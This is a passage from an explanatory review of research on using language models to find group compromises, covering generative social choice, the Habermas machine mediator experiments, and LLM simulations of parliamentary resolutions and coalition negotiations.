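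Suppose ten people vote on five neighbouring statements, which get 4, 7, 4, 9 and 2 approvals. The scores are −2, 4, −2, 8 and −6, and the best stretch runs from the second statement to the fourth, with a total of 10. It includes the third statement, which most people reject, because the statements on either side are popular. To guarantee coming within a fifth of the highest possible score with 95% probability, the formula for 100 voters requires about 64,000 statements, and everybody must vote on each one. In simulations, Blair, Armstrong and colleagues reduced the number of questions to a practical level by choosing whom to ask about which statements.

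### Several statements instead of one compromise

A group that wants to describe its opinions before it decides anything can use several statements instead of one. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) use a language model to write a short list of statements that represents the whole group. The model answers two kinds of query. In a *discriminative query*, it predicts how much a given person would like a given statement. In a *generative query*, it writes a statement that a required number of people in a given group would like as much as possible. Fish and colleagues first prove what a procedure would guarantee if the answers were perfect, then test how good the model's answers are.

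Suppose we want to choose a list of k statements for n people. In each round, the procedure chooses a statement and a group of n/k remaining people so that the lowest rating anyone in the group gives the statement is as high as possible. It adds the statement to the list, assigns it to that group, and repeats with the people who are left. The result satisfies *balanced justified representation*, which means that no group of n/k people can find a statement that they all rate at or above some level while they all rate their assigned statements below that level.

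Suppose there were such a group, and consider the first round in which one of its members receives a statement. The whole group was still available then, so the procedure could have chosen the group's own statement. It must therefore have chosen one that every recipient rates at or above that level. The group member who received it has no reason to complain, which contradicts the assumption.

With a list of one statement, the procedure looks for the proposal that is best for the least satisfied person. For the housing cooperative, that is the mixed rule, (3, 3, 3). With a list of three, each household gets its own draft. These drafts describe the households' opinions accurately, but they don't settle which rule the cooperative should adopt.

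The length of the list can make a big difference to large minorities. In the earlier example, 51 agents rank three proposals a, b, c and 49 rank them c, b, a. A list of two statements assigns 50 agents to each. Fifty members of the majority get a. The 49 minority agents are one short of half, so they share a statement with the last member of the majority. That group gets b instead of c, because the procedure picks the proposal that nobody in the group ranks last.

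*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) limits the total number of words instead of fixing the number of statements. If 100 agents have a budget of 100 words, a group of 49 can claim a statement of up to 49 words. The paper also allows for errors in the model's answers. Suppose the only errors are that predicted ratings can be off by up to one point and that the statements the model writes may win as few as 80% as many supporters as the best possible statement would. A group can then have a justified complaint only if it is at least 1.25 times the usual size and its members rate their own statement more than two points above those on the list.

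Boehmer and colleagues' program, PROSE, uses embeddings to find people with similar views and then asks GPT-4o to write a statement for them. They added the first step because GPT-4o had trouble finding coherent groups by itself. They tested PROSE on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments from 41 participants in a Polis discussion about the city of Bowling Green. People's assigned statements had average ratings of 3.4 to 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 2.8 to 3.1 when GPT-4o wrote the whole list at once from the same texts. Justified complaints were also less common with PROSE.

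However, GPT-4o also produced these ratings by playing the reviewers and participants. To avoid favouring PROSE, Boehmer and colleagues evaluated it with a different, more expensive procedure than the one it uses to predict ratings. Both procedures are supposed to estimate the same preferences, but their results correlate relatively weakly, so at least one must often be wrong. Fish and colleagues asked people directly, and 84 of 100 US residents felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by one of five statements on abortion policy.

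A language model can't always read what everyone wrote. Fish and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about preferences, a procedure with their guarantee needs either exponentially many queries or some queries that cover a fixed share of the population. If preferences have enough structure, random samples of people are sufficient, and the sample size doesn't depend on the size of the population.

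Generative queries could also supply proposals for the coalition-formation process. In the version by Boehmer and colleagues, a query requests the statement that the most members of a given group approve. If the group consists of two coalitions, and approving a statement means preferring it to the status quo, a perfect answer would reveal a compromise whenever one exists, but an imperfect answer may miss it. Suppose two coalitions have ten members each, and the best statement has 12 supporters among the 20 agents. A model that is only guaranteed to find a statement with at least 80% of the maximum support might produce one with ten supporters, too few for a larger coalition. If the best statement had 14 supporters, the same model would find one with at least 12, and the coalition could form.

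## Do these methods produce agreement among people and realistic parties?

In the simulations by Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, a program computed every vote. In the main experiment with people, participants judged compromises written by the Habermas machine, a language-model mediator that Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom.

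Participants worked in groups of about five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They communicated only with the machine, not with one another.

1. Each member has five minutes to write down her opinion in private. The average opinion was 65 words long.
2. A language model writes 16 candidate statements that might express the group's common ground. A smaller model predicts how each member would rank them, and the Schulze method picks a winner from the predicted rankings.
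3. The machine does this four times, according to Chooi and colleagues, and the members rank the four winners themselves. The Schulze method again picks the winner.
4. Each member writes a private critique of that statement.
5. The machine uses the critiques to write revised statements, which the members rank. Finally, they choose between the best revised statement and the original winner.

One question takes about 15 minutes.

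Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each to mediate. These mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after a correction for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no difference in whether the two kinds of statement included the minority's.

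This lead over amateurs is modest, and the comparison left out the critiques. In three other samples, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it. To test this, Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which a machine that had not seen the critiques wrote some of the later statements. Members ranked the statements that used their critiques higher.

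### How far opinions moved

Participants rated their own position on each question before and after the discussions. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. In the three main samples, agreement rose by 9, 9 and 6 points. If one member of a group of five joins the majority, the score rises by 40 points, so an average rise of eight points is equivalent to one such change in every five discussions. In one sample, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

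In another 75 groups, members rated one another's opinions instead of group statements, and agreement stayed the same. But opinions did converge similarly in rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's. This result is exploratory, but it suggests that a good statement from a mediator who has heard everyone privately helps people agree, whether the mediator is a human or a machine.

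In the main replication, the same team, Tessler and colleagues, recruited a representative sample of 200 people from the UK for a virtual citizens' assembly, which met for three one-hour sessions in 2023. Agreement within groups rose again. There was also some evidence that opinions shifted in the same direction across groups on five of nine questions. For example, support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%. Opinions on Brexit did not shift. The assembly heard from no experts, and the machine can't check facts, so a group that starts out misinformed may agree on a mistake.

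### How much the minority counted

Tessler and colleagues used a text embedding to place every opinion and statement on a line between "yes" and "no". They calculated which mixture of the members' opinions came closest to each group statement. The minority made up 29% of a group on average. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 in the revised one, presumably because the first statement drew more criticism from the minority.

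The positions on this line correlate with participants' own ratings at 0.64, so they are only a rough guide to what people think. The encoder belongs to the same family as sentence-T5-XL, which was right less than half the time when wording and opinion conflicted. Using only the direction from "no" to "yes" should reduce the influence of wording but probably not eliminate it.

When members changed their minds, they moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

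### Endorsing a statement and accepting a decision

The experiment had no coalitions. Each group was fixed, and the outcome was a text with no consequences. Participants didn't compare the text with a status quo. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. In the housing cooperative, all three households could endorse "We want to share the work but disagree about which kind matters most" and still have no rule.

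The machine's lead over the human mediators was also measured with old models, and a current model might beat them by much more. The machine consists of two versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, trained further on participants' ratings. It did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a newer model that had only received instructions, but both are long out of date. The findings about critiques and about reading other people's opinions depend less on which model writes the text.

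### Criticism and later experiments

Critics have questioned the machine's purpose as well as its voting rule. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an objection by Volpe, who argues that Habermas did not want deliberation to aim at consensus. In Habermas's theory, some consensus must already exist for the right kind of discussion to take place. Palomo Hernández adds that the choices of training data, target and voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for.

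Spang and Coeckelbergh, in *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, object that the machine ignores how much an issue matters to each person. It gives every member one equal vote, even if the whole burden of a decision would fall on one of them. Rankings in general have a similar problem, because they don't show how strongly anyone feels. But asking people how strongly they feel would invite them to exaggerate. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give this as a reason for using rankings. An earlier version of the machine used numerical scores, and its designers tried rules for combining them that ranged from weighting everyone equally to counting only the most dissatisfied member.

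The 2026 paper also reports that the simulated election contributed more to the Habermas machine's success than any other part, so the choice among candidate statements seems to matter more than how well the model writes each one. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2026) uses social choice to guide the text as the model writes it. The resulting statements suit the worst-served agent better than the Habermas machine's do.

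AI support doesn't always help people in a minority. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) studies groups in which a junior member disagrees with senior ones. Junior members rated their psychological safety (how safe they felt to speak up) at 4.25 on average without AI, 4.08 with AI counterarguments and 3.17 with AI mediation. They also felt more marginalised with mediation than without it (4.42 against 3.46). The ratings varied widely within each condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

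In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and language-model agents described the same abstract shape to one another over 40 rounds. When one participant in eight was an agent, the final descriptions were 8% more similar than in all-human groups. This is evidence that a few agents can help a group settle on shared words. It is only weak evidence about compromise, because nobody loses anything by adopting another participant's description of a shape.

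### Use on real platforms

Practical systems mostly use AI for parts of the process other than writing compromises. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes discussions in six middle-income countries on an online platform from Stanford University. Groups of eight to ten people talked by video while the platform managed the queue of speakers, encouraged quiet members, stepped in when someone was uncivil and moved the group through the agenda. It also prompted each group to come up with two questions for a panel of experts. But the policy proposals came from the organisers' briefing materials, and the platform didn't write compromises between them.

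Polis and Remesh come closer to the coalition model. Both platforms sort participants into clusters by how they vote, and Chooi and colleagues explain that both favour statements with high approval in every cluster. If we think of the clusters as coalitions, such a statement is a good candidate for a merge. But the participants write the statements themselves, and nobody joins or leaves a coalition, so these platforms don't test the process of Elkind and colleagues. *United for Change* contains no trial on such a platform.

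*Cyber-human social co-operating system* (2025) describes the design of an application that calculates compromises. Participants rank the options and enter the range of outcomes they would accept. The application then looks for a proposal within everyone's range, a compromise between existing options, and a new option that would resolve the conflict. If the participants still disagree, a facilitator changes the options and they enter their preferences again.

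All these systems take up people's time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that even with a fast mediator, participants have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. A representative would have to predict what its person wants. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested this with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers had chosen between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes. Language models trained on some of these choices predicted the others better than the rule that people always side with the candidate who matches their political orientation.

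Groups made up only of AI representatives may behave differently from groups of people, though. *Can LLMs deliberate?* examines 1,980 discussions among five language-model agents on topics from citizens' assemblies. The agents' discussions scored about the same as people's for quality (2.94 against 2.98) but much lower for diversity of perspectives (6.5 against 18.8). Human groups moved closer together as they talked, while the agents moved further apart.

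### Drafting resolutions for a parliament

Political parties publish their positions and vote on the record, so researchers can compare simulations with real events. *PoliCon* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from 2,225 records of the European Parliament between 2009 and 2022. A language model receives an issue, the positions of two, four or six parties, and their randomly assigned shares of the seats, then writes a resolution to meet a given aim. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, estimates what share of each party would vote for the resolution.

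In one example, the model needs a two-thirds majority for a resolution on falling milk prices. The Greens have 50% of the seats, two other parties have 20% each and a fourth has 10%. The model proposes a fund of €600 million, among other measures. An estimated 50% of the Greens, 90% and 70% of the two parties with 20% of the seats, and 30% of the smallest party vote for the resolution. That adds up to 60% of the parliament, so it fails.

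The table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came first most often among the six models tested, with a rule that adopts the largest party's position unchanged. The first three rows show the share of resolutions that passed, and the last two show support on a scale from 0 to 9.

| Aim | Largest party's position, 2 parties | Largest party's position, 6 parties | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2 parties | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 6 parties |
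|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple majority | 80% | 73% | 88% | 90% |
| two-thirds majority | 45% | 28% | 53% | 58% |
| simple majority, one party has a veto | 46% | 44% | 61% | 70% |
| support in the least satisfied party | 2.61 | 1.74 | 4.60 | 3.51 |
| average support across parties | 5.07 | 4.79 | 6.39 | 6.68 |

The models do more than copy the largest party. They find simple majorities easily but have difficulty finding two-thirds majorities, and they often leave one party dissatisfied. They had more difficulty with security and civil rights than with industry.

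Part of the difficulty comes from the scoring, which rounds each party's support down to a whole number of tenths, so even a unanimous party counts as 9 out of 10. A simple majority requires a weighted average of 5. If a party with 54% of the seats votes yes unanimously and everyone else votes no, the average is 4.86 and the resolution fails, although it would pass in a real parliament. This may help explain why, with only two parties, the larger one's own position fails a fifth of the time. The two-thirds test is also too strict. If parties with 70% of the seats vote yes unanimously and the rest vote no, the average is 6.3, below the required 6.67.

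Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on the largest party and rarely unite the smaller ones. Their measure of the largest party's contribution relative to the others was between 0.91 and 0.95 in successful cases, compared with 0.58 to 0.67 in failed cases. But these figures combine simple and two-thirds majorities, and a two-thirds majority is impossible without the support of any party that holds more than a third of the seats. The models' scores for the different parties also resembled the parties' real voting results, even though the seats were random, which is better evidence of bias. Models whose scores varied less between parties generally did better.

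The simulated votes are reasonably realistic. On real resolutions, the estimates correlate with the actual votes at 0.83, with an average error of 1.36 points, or about 14% of a party's members. For texts written by models, the estimates differ from human ratings by 1.61 points on average. But the success rates come from models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. The test also gives the model only one attempt, and parties can't make counterproposals or form alliances.

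### Simulating coalition talks

*Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents* (Moghimifar, Li and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to simulate coalition talks. It used real coalition agreements from six European countries between 2011 and 2013, with two agents representing the two governing parties. For each statement in a party's manifesto, the agents had up to three rounds to support it, oppose it, refine it or trade it against another. The aim was to predict whether the real agreement included the statement fully, partly or not at all.

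With GPT-3.5, the negotiating agents scored 46.5 on average across the 12 parties, where 100 would be perfect. The same model scored 45.7 when it guessed each outcome without negotiation. Negotiation therefore added very little, even though the agents received feedback based on how well their results matched the real agreement. The correct answers are also uncertain, because GPT-4 determined them and no person checked its work. These results are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what language models can do.

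*Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) simulates the talks that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. Ordinary language models are trained to be agreeable and neutral, which makes them poor partisans. Van Mulders and colleagues therefore trained a separate version of Google's Gemma 3 for each party. They first trained each version to speak as its party, then to prefer the party's answers to neutral or opposing ones. During the talks, each agent also looked up relevant passages in its party's manifesto.

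The three parties were the nationalist N-VA, the Christian democratic CD&V and the liberal Open Vld. They negotiated 22 policy areas over four rounds. An agent acting as *formateur*, the politician who leads coalition talks in Belgium, drafted and revised the agreement. This agent was the N-VA model, instructed to be a neutral broker and given each party's voting power. In early tests, a formateur without party training had favoured moderate parties despite having the same information.

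Another model then traced each provision of the final agreement back to the manifestos. A party scored 3 points for a provision that survived intact, 2 for one that was weakened and 1 for one that combined its ideas with other parties' ideas.

| Party | Share of the three parties' seats | Share of influence, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| N-VA | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| CD&V | 27.1% | 31.8% |
| Open Vld | 22.9% | 28.2% |

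The order was the same in all three runs, which shows the simulation is stable. But N-VA's first place is unsurprising because its own model wrote the agreement. Van Mulders and colleagues leave tests with other formateurs to future work.

They also compared the simulated provisions with the agreement the three parties signed. On average, 9.9% of the provisions were present in it, 35.9% were partly present and 54.2% were absent. Many of the absent ones contained invented details, such as a target of spending 1.15% of national income on education. Only 4% of provisions with no basis in any manifesto or opening position were fully present, compared with 14% of those that the talks left unchanged. A user could therefore discard the least reliable provisions without knowing the real outcome.

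It is harder to say whether a 46% match, counting partial matches, is good, because the three parties' manifestos might match the real agreement just as well without any negotiation. In Moghimifar and colleagues' data, more than 46% of the manifesto statements were at least partly included in the real agreement for 10 of the 12 parties. Those figures come from other countries and a different grading model, so they are only a rough comparison. Gemma 3 was also released years after the Flemish agreement, so its training data may include the agreement.

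Both simulations also start from coalitions that really formed. The N-VA agent could not look for other partners, so the simulation doesn't test whether the three parties would have chosen one another. Van Mulders and colleagues mention alternative coalitions as a possible extension.
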